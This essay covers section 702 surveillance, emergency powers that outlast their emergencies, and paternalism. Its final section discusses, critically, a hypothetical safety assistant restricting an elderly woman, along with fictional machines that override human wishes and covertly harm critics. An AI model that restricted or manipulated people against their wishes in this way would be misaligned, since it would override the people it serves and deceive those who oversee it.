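In 2008 Congress gave a legal basis to the part of STELLARWIND that captured the contents of messages, in section 702 of FISA. The section lets the government collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want, and their rules for choosing targets and handling data. The court reviews the rules but not the list of targets.

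An agency can target people who aren't suspected terrorists, as long as it expects them to have or communicate "foreign intelligence information", which includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign affairs. By 2024 the court had approved certifications covering terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and foreign governments. A power that Congress had justified largely by terrorism had therefore become a general tool for gathering foreign intelligence.

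The number of targets has roughly quadrupled since the government began publishing it. The 2013 figure comes from the intelligence director's first yearly report, the 2017 figure from HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and the rest from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

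| Year | Estimated targets under section 702 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 |
| 2017 | 129,080 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

Growth on this scale doesn't prove mission creep. ODNI attributes changes in the figures to factors including world events, technology and shifting priorities. It also counts every phone number or email address as a separate target unless it knows several belong to one person, so the rise may partly reflect people using more accounts. But the published totals aren't broken down by type of threat, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase relates to terrorism.

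The agencies have a much better case for section 702 than they had for the telephone records. Klein, a law professor and former chairman of the PCLOB, made that case to the Senate in *Review and Reform* (2026). Much of the most valuable foreign intelligence passes through networks in the United States, where the government can collect it cheaply, safely and quickly. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, wrote to the courier to ask about explosives. The FBI stopped Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway.

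In its July 2014 report on the section 702 programme, the oversight board called the information collected "valuable and effective in protecting the nation's security" and counted about 30 cases in which it had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot. Three of the board's members had just rejected the telephone programme, so their approval carries some weight. In 2023 the board again found that the country was safer with section 702 than without it, but it split over searches for Americans. The journalist Eric Tucker reported that the three-member majority wanted the FBI and other agencies to get a court's approval before reading Americans' communications. The majority had seen little evidence that the FBI's millions of searches for Americans had been very useful.

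The board issued a third report in April 2026, after the government had removed all but one of its members. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) cites the report's finding that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from section 702. This figure shows that the agencies rely heavily on the programme, but it does not show how many of those articles would have been impossible without it. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes civil liberties groups' doubts about the report.

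### Searching what is already there

The section 702 collection also includes messages that Americans send to foreigners. The government may not target Americans under this section, but analysts can search the collected messages for an American's name, email address or phone number without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search. Until 2024 the FBI could run such searches purely to find evidence of ordinary crimes, which let it use data collected for foreign intelligence in domestic policing.

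Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, defends the searches. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) quotes his testimony that the government shouldn't need a separate warrant for information it has already collected for intelligence purposes. ODNI adds that a search collects nothing new, and that it may identify the victims of a foreign cyberattack or clear someone who shares a terrorist's name. Opponents argue that the government avoided needing a warrant only by promising that it was interested in foreigners. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated the searches as separate from the original collection under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and a lower court later ruled that the searches in its case were unconstitutional.

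The FBI did not publish the number of its searches until 2022. The table combines ODNI's figures with earlier ones from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which favours a warrant requirement.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | Every search of systems that included section 702 data |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | Every search, after a change to the systems |
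| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once, without "filter" searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once, without "filter" searches |

The number of searches fell in 2022 because of a small change to the FBI's systems. They had included section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out, and after the change the agent had to opt in. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from one effort to find victims of foreign hackers, but even excluding those, the number fell by about 87 per cent. Many of the earlier searches had evidently happened only because the systems included the data by default.

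Some of the searches were improper. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify a search. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI also ran baseless searches for protesters, journalists and members of Congress.

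The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the violations back to about 2016. Many arose because FBI staff misunderstood the rules, and running searches in large batches multiplied their mistakes. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems and training in 2019, but overseers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021. Compliance improved with further measures, including advance approval for sensitive searches and escalating penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules. The inspector general found that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped by 2025, but considered one year of evidence too little to call the problem solved.

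The agencies' own *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9 per cent of searches for Americans followed the rules. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gives a figure of 98.5 per cent, from the oversight board's 2026 report. If either rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 to 110 broke the rules.

The reported decline in FBI searches is disputed because some searches were not counted. In August 2024 the Justice Department discovered that FBI agents had been using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let them pick out one person's messages. The FBI hadn't regarded this as a search, so it had not recorded the reasons, obtained approval or submitted the results for audit. The department later decided that it was a search, and the FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. Just Security concludes that the true totals and compliance rates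 for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. That is right, but the decline may still be real, since agents may have used the filter rarely. The limits on searches depended on the definition of a search, which the FBI applied itself.

### Blame for the missed attack

After a terrorist attack, the public and Congress ask which officials missed the warning signs. If an agency reads an innocent person's email, that person usually never finds out. Officials who expect blame for missing a plot, but not for reading innocent people's email, have a personal reason to collect and search too much, even if they have no wish to spy on anyone.

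Suppose a search has a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing a plot that everyone else would miss, and an agent considers blame for a missed attack 10,000 times as bad as a reprimand. On average, skipping the search is then as bad for the agent as a tenth of a reprimand. The agent will search if needless searches go unpunished, but not if more than one in ten leads to a reprimand. The number of searches therefore depends on how the FBI assigns blame, not on the privacy of the person whose messages turn up.

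The FBI's experience fits this account. After the new penalties and audits, some employees became reluctant to search at all, and several witnesses told the inspector general that agents might be missing critical threats. The inspector general didn't investigate why searches had declined, so the evidence is anecdotal. Just Security uses it to argue for warrants, since an agent would risk only a refusal if a judge decided each request. By the government's figures, requiring warrants only when the American being searched for had been in touch with a target would cut the number needed by 62 to 98 per cent. For the 7,413 search terms of 2025, that would mean roughly 150 to 2,800 applications a year.

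Members of Congress face the same pressure. In Newsmax's *House OKs Bill to Extend Divisive US Surveillance Program* (2026), Republican congressman Chip Roy complains that intelligence officials always answer proposals for a warrant requirement with "People will die if you do this." A legislator who votes for the requirement could face that accusation after the next attack, but no comparable event would expose an opponent of the requirement to blame.

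### The 2024 renewal

Section 702 expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. In April 2024 Congress renewed it for two years, after a warrant requirement failed in the House by a single vote. The new law banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime and turned many of the FBI's internal rules into legal requirements, but it also widened the scope of section 702.

First, it added the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the FISA court refused the government's first drug certification because its rules for handling Americans' information were too loose. The court approved an amended version in April. Congress made the change openly, and the threat is serious, since overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But the same argument would justify adding other threats that kill many people.

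The law also expanded the range of companies that must help with surveillance. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, which suggests that the definition might otherwise have covered them. It made the change after the FISA courts had ruled that one company fell outside the old definition. The government kept secret what kind of company it was.

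In March 2026 Wyden told the Senate about another classified legal matter connected with section 702. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his prediction that Americans "will be stunned that it took so long" to declassify it.

### The lapse of 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved another year of collection but objected to some of the agencies' methods. The ruling is classified, but *The New York Times* revealed it in April, according to The American Prospect (2026). According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI was using another filter like the one it had switched off, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the ruling describes "serious abuses". He added that a category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that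 the FBI refused to explain why. The 2024 law sets a 180-day deadline for reviewing such rulings for release. That deadline passed on 13 September, and in November Macon (2026) reported in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* that the ruling was still secret.

Congress meanwhile failed to agree on renewing section 702. President Trump, who had opposed it when Joe Biden was president, now wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, and supporters argued that the war with Iran made the programme essential. Opponents in both parties wanted to require warrants.

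| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House | Five years, with revisions | Failed; members accepted an extension to 30 April |
| 29 April | House | Three years, with new checks but no warrants | Passed, 235–191 |
| 30 April | House | A 45-day stopgap from the Senate | Passed, 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate | Taking up the House's three-year bill | Failed, 47–52 |
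| 11 June | House | Another short extension, needing two thirds | Failed, 198–218 |

The House's three-year bill also banned a digital dollar, a provision Senate leaders refused to accept. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats in the June vote. Six days later, 19 House Republicans voted against the short extension, according to DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026).

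Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, but the collection continued. The court's approval runs until March 2027 whether or not the statute is in force, and companies still have to comply. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fox News that "there has not been a lapse" (*Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, but he still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might begin to refuse to comply.

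The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of section 702, then urged Republicans to renew it before the new Congress met. In Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026), he predicts that a later version would be "a very different 702". The Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed adding the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A coalition of civil liberties groups objected that legislators would then have no separate vote on warrants and would have to accept warrantless searches or vote against the whole defence budget.

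Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defence bill in the second half of November. Warner thought section 702 could be renewed that year only by attaching it to a larger bill. Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass before January. In that case, the new Congress would have until mid-March, when the court's approval runs out, to decide whether to require warrants.

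## Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

While a danger lasts, an emergency power lets a government do things that ordinary law forbids, such as holding a suspect without charge or closing every bank in the country. Legislatures often grant such powers in a hurry, expecting them to be temporary. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired in June 2026, but other emergency powers have stayed in force for decades.

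A temporary power usually becomes permanent through a series of small decisions. The government declares an emergency, and when the power is due to expire, those in charge renew it because whoever lets it lapse will be blamed for the next attack. After some years, officials depend on it for routine work, and the legislature copies it into ordinary law. Along the way, officials may also use it for purposes that have little to do with the original danger.

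### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs compared this pattern to a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan*, his 1987 history of the growth of American government. The federal government expands suddenly in a war or depression, and afterwards it shrinks, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis.

Higgs argued that voters in a crisis demand action, and that the government can hide the cost by giving orders instead of raising taxes, as when it conscripts soldiers rather than paying enough to attract volunteers. In his account, once the crisis is over, the new agencies and the firms that profit from them lobby to keep them. By then, courts have approved the new powers and the public has come to see them as normal. Higgs put particular weight on this change in public attitudes.

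The ratchet is not very clear in federal spending, which was about 10 per cent of national output in 1940, more than 40 per cent at the height of the Second World War and about 11 per cent in 1948. But a power can remain in law for decades at almost no cost, and Higgs thought spending was a poor measure because what matters is the range of decisions the government can make for people.

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies, but later presidents used it for other purposes. Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed every American bank in March 1933, and Congress quickly amended it to cover peacetime emergencies. In 1971 Richard Nixon put a 10 per cent charge on many imports. According to the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), his administration invoked the 1917 act only afterwards, to defend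 the charge against a legal challenge. In 1977 Congress confined the act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies.

### Forty-seven years of emergency over Iran

In 1973 a Senate committee began examining emergency powers. The history writer Becky Little says the committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* quotes Senator Frank Church's warning that such powers were "like a loaded gun lying around the house".

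The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four national emergencies then in effect and set rules for new ones. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it for another year. The act also required each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency, but both ignored this requirement for decades. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it can't override the executive with votes that bypass the president. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

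Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and froze Iranian government assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Ronald Reagan renewed the emergency that November because relations weren't yet normal and the two countries were still carrying out the agreements that had freed the hostages (Reagan Library, 1981). Donald Trump gave almost exactly the same explanation when he renewed it in 2020 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, Federal Register, 2020). He renewed it again in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and has also renewed a separate Iran emergency that dates from 1995 (Federal Register, 2026).

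EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center counted 51 active national emergencies on 5 November 2026. A 2019 Brennan Center guide listed 136 statutory powers that become available during a national emergency, though a president must specify which ones he is using.

The number of emergencies makes the situation sound more dramatic than it is, since most of them are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. The Iran renewals also have real grounds. A tribunal in The Hague has continued to hear claims under the 1981 agreements, and few people would call relations between the United States and Iran normal. But the United States is on bad terms with some government at nearly any time, so "not yet normal" can justify renewals indefinitely.

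### Britain, France and Egypt

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, called its powers draconian. Police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge for two days, and for five more with Jenkins's approval. He could also bar people from Great Britain without a conviction. The act was to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

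The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974 and renewed it or passed new versions of it for the next quarter of a century. In 1984 it extended the detention powers, which it had granted because of Northern Ireland, to international terrorism. Labour voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, and Conservatives accused it of being soft on terrorists. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1988 that the police were holding suspects too long without bringing them before a judge, the government kept the seven-day limit by declaring a public emergency under the human rights convention.

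The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely settled the conflict in Northern Ireland. Parliament then replaced the temporary act with the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no expiry date and covers political, religious and ideological violence of any origin. The new act limited the government more in some ways, requiring a judge to approve detention beyond 48 hours and removing the power to bar people from Great Britain. Ministers no longer had to claim that the law was temporary, which made it easier to debate what a permanent one should contain.

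French President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in Paris that killed 130 people. He used a 1955 law from the Algerian war that let officials search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, the interior ministry had used it to confine about two dozen climate activists during the UN climate conference in Paris, and France's highest administrative court allowed this.

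On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Hollande extended the emergency instead. Parliament had voted for six extensions by the time it finally ended on 1 November 2017. A new law had just moved milder versions of four powers into ordinary law:

- setting up security zones around events
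- closing places of worship
- restricting a suspect's movements, usually to the town where the suspect lives
- searching homes, now with a judge's approval

Parliament gave these four an expiry date at the end of 2020, postponed it, and made them permanent in July 2021.

Egypt's much harsher state of emergency began after gunmen assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981. It let the government detain people without charge, censor newspapers, ban gatherings and send civilians to special security courts. Parliament, which Hosni Mubarak's party dominated, renewed it for two or three years at a time until a revolution removed him in 2011. The military council that took over let it expire on 31 May 2012.

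Egypt's 2014 constitution limits a state of emergency to three months, renewable once for three more. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared one in April 2017 after bombings at two churches, and it lasted until October 2021. When each six-month period ran out, the government let the emergency lapse briefly and then declared a new one. Days after Sisi ended it, parliament gave him broad security powers under the country's terrorism law.

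### Is the ratchet a general rule?

In their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that if every emergency left Americans with less liberty, two centuries of wars and panics should have left them with hardly any. Instead, civil liberties expanded over the twentieth century, sometimes in reaction to wartime abuses. They also find it unclear how emergencies would cause a lasting loss of liberty. The inertia that keeps an emergency law in force should also make it hard to pass, and legislators who expect a law to be permanent can take that into account before they vote. A power may survive because officials have learned that it is useful in normal times too.

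Several emergency powers did end, some of them quite quickly.

| Power | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Sedition Act, against criticism of the government | 1798 | 1801 | Its expiry date arrived |
| British wartime identity cards | 1939 | 1952 | The government abolished them after a judge criticised their use in peacetime |
| Holding British terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge | 2006 | 2011 | Ministers didn't ask Parliament to renew it |
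| Most temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act | 2020 | 2022 | A two-year limit ran out |
| US national emergency over Covid-19 | 2020 | 2023 | Congress passed a joint resolution and President Biden signed it |

The pandemic is the strongest counterexample to the claim that emergency measures always outlast the emergency. Governments closed schools, shops and borders on a scale with few precedents in peacetime, and nearly all of these restrictions were gone within about three years. Voters had a strong reason to want them lifted because they disrupted almost everybody's life every day, whereas most voters don't notice any effect from sanctions on foreigners or the detention of a few hundred suspects.

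The few pandemic powers that lasted longer, or that governments used for other ends, fit this explanation. American border officials kept expelling migrants under a public health order until May 2023, long after most Americans were no longer under restrictions. The Biden administration used an emergency statute to try to cancel $430 billion in student debt, which would have benefited many voters, but the Supreme Court blocked it.

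Posner and Vermeule are therefore right that the ratchet isn't a general law, but their argument about inertia is weaker. A legislature that would normally take years to agree on new detention powers may pass them in a week after a bombing, and no comparable shock forces it to repeal them. Their point about total liberty also doesn't rule out a ratchet in particular powers, since Americans can have more freedom of speech than in 1918 and still live under a national emergency over Iran declared in 1979.

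Evidence from many countries is more about the misuse of emergency powers than about how long they last. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared how easily these let a government declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. In a 2022 article they found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They hadn't expected this, since the powers exist to help governments save lives. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with such constitutions may also be worse governed in other ways, which a statistical comparison can't fully rule out.

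Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Some were probably in trouble before they declared an emergency, so the declarations themselves account for only part of the higher risk.

### What the tariff ruling settled

A US president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The act lets the president regulate or prohibit imports of certain property but doesn't specifically authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and used the act to tax imports from nearly every country. By April the tariff on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent.

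On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't include the power to tax them, and that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it says so plainly and sets limits. No earlier president had claimed that the act, passed in 1977, gave them this power.

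Chief Justice John Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. The government had argued that judges should read emergency statutes broadly because nobody can foresee what an emergency will require. Roberts responded by quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 statement that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and pointed to the Iran emergency and dozens of others still in force. He added that, under the government's position, the president could impose unlimited tariffs after making a declaration that no court could review, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case.

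The tariff ruling limits what a president can do in this kind of emergency, but not when he can declare one. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the cases, points out in *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Court avoided deciding how far judges must defer to a president who says an emergency exists. Somin wants judges to demand proof that it does.

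Within hours Trump used another statute, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, to impose a 10 per cent tariff, which he soon raised to 15 per cent. Tuccille (2026), in *The Supreme Court Didn't Fully End the Trade War*, doubts that this statute applied either, since it requires a serious balance-of-payments deficit. But section 122 caps tariffs at 15 per cent and 150 days, and longer-lasting alternatives require an investigation first. Trump conceded that using other laws would be "a little more complicated" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court backs congressional power in tariff ruling*). The courts therefore limited his power, even if he kept much of his policy.

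In Michigan, a 1976 law ends an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extends it. When legislators refused to extend the pandemic emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law with no time limit. The state's supreme court ruled against her on 2 October. Days later, the state health department issued new mask rules and limits on gatherings under other statutes, according to *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) from the Mackinac Center, a think tank whose legal arm helped bring the case. The legislature repealed the 1945 law in 2021 through a citizens' petition, which a governor can't veto. In 2022, Whitmer vetoed eight bills to limit emergency powers.

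### Who has to vote

How long an emergency power lasts depends a good deal on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can keep an emergency going by giving notice each year. If every member votes, Congress needs 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators to end one against his will, so he can keep it with the support of 34 senators. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress voted to continue them, he would need majorities in both chambers.

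This difference decided the dispute over Trump's border emergency of February 2019, which he declared to pay for a wall after Congress refused him the money. Both chambers voted to end it, the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress can also avoid voting. In March 2025 House Republicans passed a rule that the rest of the year's session didn't count as calendar days, which suspended the deadline for a vote on the emergencies behind the first tariffs.

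A required vote doesn't guarantee a serious review. Parliament had to renew Britain's 1974 act regularly. If each yearly vote had carried even a 5 per cent chance of ending the act, it would have had only about a one-in-four chance of surviving 25 votes. In practice the government could rely on its majority, as Mubarak could in a far less free parliament.

One remedy is to make each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should renew them every two months, first by a simple majority and then by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Under a milder rule in South Africa's constitution, an emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs 60 per cent. Such rules keep a government from relying on its own party alone, but they also let a minority, just over a fifth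 of members at the 80 per cent stage, end a power that the country still needs.

The American proposals of November 2026 would require only ordinary legislation. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that Congress now has an opportunity to start limiting these powers. According to EconoTimes, he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver would let a declaration under the National Emergencies Act last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. After that, only a new law could continue it. Measures under IEEPA would end after 30 or 60 days unless extended, and courts could examine whether the threat is unusual and extraordinary. The Brennan Center has proposed a 30-day limit for emergencies in general.

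The time limits and the judicial review depend on each other. Without a court willing to examine the facts, a president could replace an expired emergency with a new declaration, as Sisi did. A court that rules only on the facts may take a year to decide, while a two-week deadline works without a lawsuit. In a forthcoming chapter on emergency powers, Braver and Somin make the same case for combining the two (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

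Short deadlines would also force Congress to decide what to do with the 51 existing emergencies. It could renew them all in one bill with little scrutiny, or write the sanctions it wants to keep into ordinary law. Higgs might count the second option as another example of the ratchet effect, but members would at least have to say which sanctions they want and why.

Senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Mike Lee have supported bills to set a 30-day limit on emergency declarations, but none has become law. Any such bill needs the signature of the president whose powers it would limit, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

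## When the protector restricts the person it protects

An elderly woman who lives alone creates some of her own danger when she stands on a stool to reach a shelf, cooks when tired or walks to the shop on icy mornings. An assistant told only to keep her safe would see these choices as sources of risk, just like burglars and bad wiring.

Suppose her chance of serious harm is 10 per cent a year. Six percentage points come from things she chooses to do, two from other people and two from illnesses that nobody can prevent. A good lock and a filter for phone scams might remove the two points that come from other people. After that, the only way to make her safer is to restrict her.

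Two science fiction writers took this reasoning to extremes soon after the Second World War. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids come to a small town with a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They stop people from driving and cooking because cars and knives can injure them, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. Anyone who stays unhappy gets drugs or brain surgery. The story assumes that the humanoids can prevent almost any injury, that guarding people comes before obeying them, and that people lose nothing of value when they stop doing things for themselves.

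In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines manage the world economy and may not let humanity come to harm. They deliberately make small errors that cause members of an anti-Machine movement to lose their positions, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the Machines. Asimov assumes that the Machines know what is good for humanity and that slight harm to a few people is enough to secure it. A real assistant would have neither the humanoids' power nor the Machines' knowledge, so it would restrict people and often be wrong about whether this helped them.

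### Soft and hard paternalism

Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* (2002): the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will do the person good.

Locking the front door meets all three conditions if the woman never agreed to it. If she asked the assistant in October to keep her in on icy days, the second condition fails because she agreed in advance. If her daughter wants the door locked so that she herself can stop worrying at work, the third condition fails, and the lock is harder to justify because it is no longer for the woman's sake.

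John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. But he allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto a broken bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man wanted to cross the river, not fall into it. Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a general position, soft paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state has to intervene briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary.

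On an icy morning, a soft paternalist would let the assistant hold the door shut long enough to tell the woman about the ice and check that she has understood. If she still wants to go, the assistant has to open it. A hard paternalist thinks the assistant may sometimes keep it shut even then.

Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the woman wants above all to avoid another broken hip, and wrongly believes her shoes grip on ice, a weak paternalist would stop her because the walk defeats her own aim. But if she cares more about her morning chat at the shop than her hip, only a strong paternalist would stop her, on the grounds that her priorities are wrong.

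Taken literally, an instruction to keep her safe goes further than any of these positions because it gives freedom no weight. Even hard paternalists usually hold only that safety outweighs freedom in some cases. Dworkin considers it very implausible that a benefit to the person is always enough to justify restricting them, because this ignores the means the protector uses.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two main arguments against paternalism. The first is that it violates a right to autonomy, whether or not it works. The second is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. This second argument is partly a question of fact, and some of the best evidence comes from American nursing homes.

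### Tied to a chair

In the late 1980s, staff in American nursing homes tied down about 40 per cent of residents with belts, vests or wrist straps, mainly to stop them from falling. The federal Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 gave residents the right to be free of restraints that their medical symptoms did not require. The share of residents restrained fell to about 21 per cent by 1991, about 5 per cent by 2007, and less than 2 per cent by the mid-2010s.

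If restraints had prevented serious injuries, removing them should have caused more. In a study published in 1992, Mary Tinetti and colleagues followed 397 nursing home residents for a year. Falls seriously injured 17 per cent of the residents whom staff restrained and 5 per cent of the others. Staff probably restrained the people most likely to fall, which could explain much of that gap, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

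In a 1999 study of 16 nursing homes by Richard Neufeld and colleagues, staff training cut the use of restraints from 41 to 4 per cent of residents over two years. The share of residents with moderate or serious injuries fell from 7.5 to 4.4 per cent, but falls and minor injuries increased. The study had no control group, so something else may have reduced the injuries. In a 2012 German trial, Sascha Köpke and colleagues randomly assigned 36 homes to a programme for reducing restraints or to a control group. After six months, the programme homes restrained 22.6 per cent of residents and the control homes 29.1 per cent, with no detectable difference in falls or fractures.

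The evidence that restraints cause serious injuries is suggestive, but the evidence that they prevent such injuries is very poor. Restraints may plausibly fail to prevent injuries because people who can't walk lose muscle and balance, and some residents strangled themselves while trying to get free. Restraint is an example of control that creates its own danger, but a nursing home that counted only falls would still have had a reason to keep using the belts.

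Homes can also restrict residents in ways that are harder to see. In 2021, *The New York Times* found that at least 21 per cent of residents were on antipsychotic drugs, which can sedate people. The official figure was under 15 per cent because it left out residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, and the newspaper found that some homes had given residents that diagnosis without good grounds.

Restraints are an easy case for critics of paternalism because they seem to fail even at protecting people. Robert Perske, a chaplain at an American institution for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about protection that works. In "The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded" (1972), he described visiting Scandinavia, where people with such disabilities did ordinary jobs and got around cities, with the risks that this involved. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety",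 and he thought that staff in American institutions, by removing those risks, took away much of what makes a life worth living.

Perske's phrase "dignity of risk" is now common in care for disabled and elderly people. He argued partly that people learn by taking risks. A man who never crosses a street alone never learns to do it safely, so his dependence appears to confirm that he needs protection. This argument is weaker for a woman with advancing dementia, who is losing skills whatever she practises. For her, the case for risk depends on what she enjoys and values now.

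### When the person cannot decide

A man with severe dementia who walks toward a motorway because he thinks he is late for work has not chosen to risk his life. Hardly anyone would object to stopping him, and soft paternalism allows it.

Dworkin defended a wider range of interference, arguing against Mill that society may sometimes restrict a choice to protect a person's ability to make later ones. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of drugs that destroy the mind. It also describes a justification based on hypothetical agreement. Anyone can become depressed, so we might all agree in advance to a short intervention against suicide that lets doctors find out whether someone is ill and try to treat the illness.

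These defences have inherent limits. If the reason for stopping someone is that they don't understand a danger, that reason no longer applies once they understand it. Protecting someone's future freedom is a poor reason to lock an 88-year-old woman indoors for the rest of her life.

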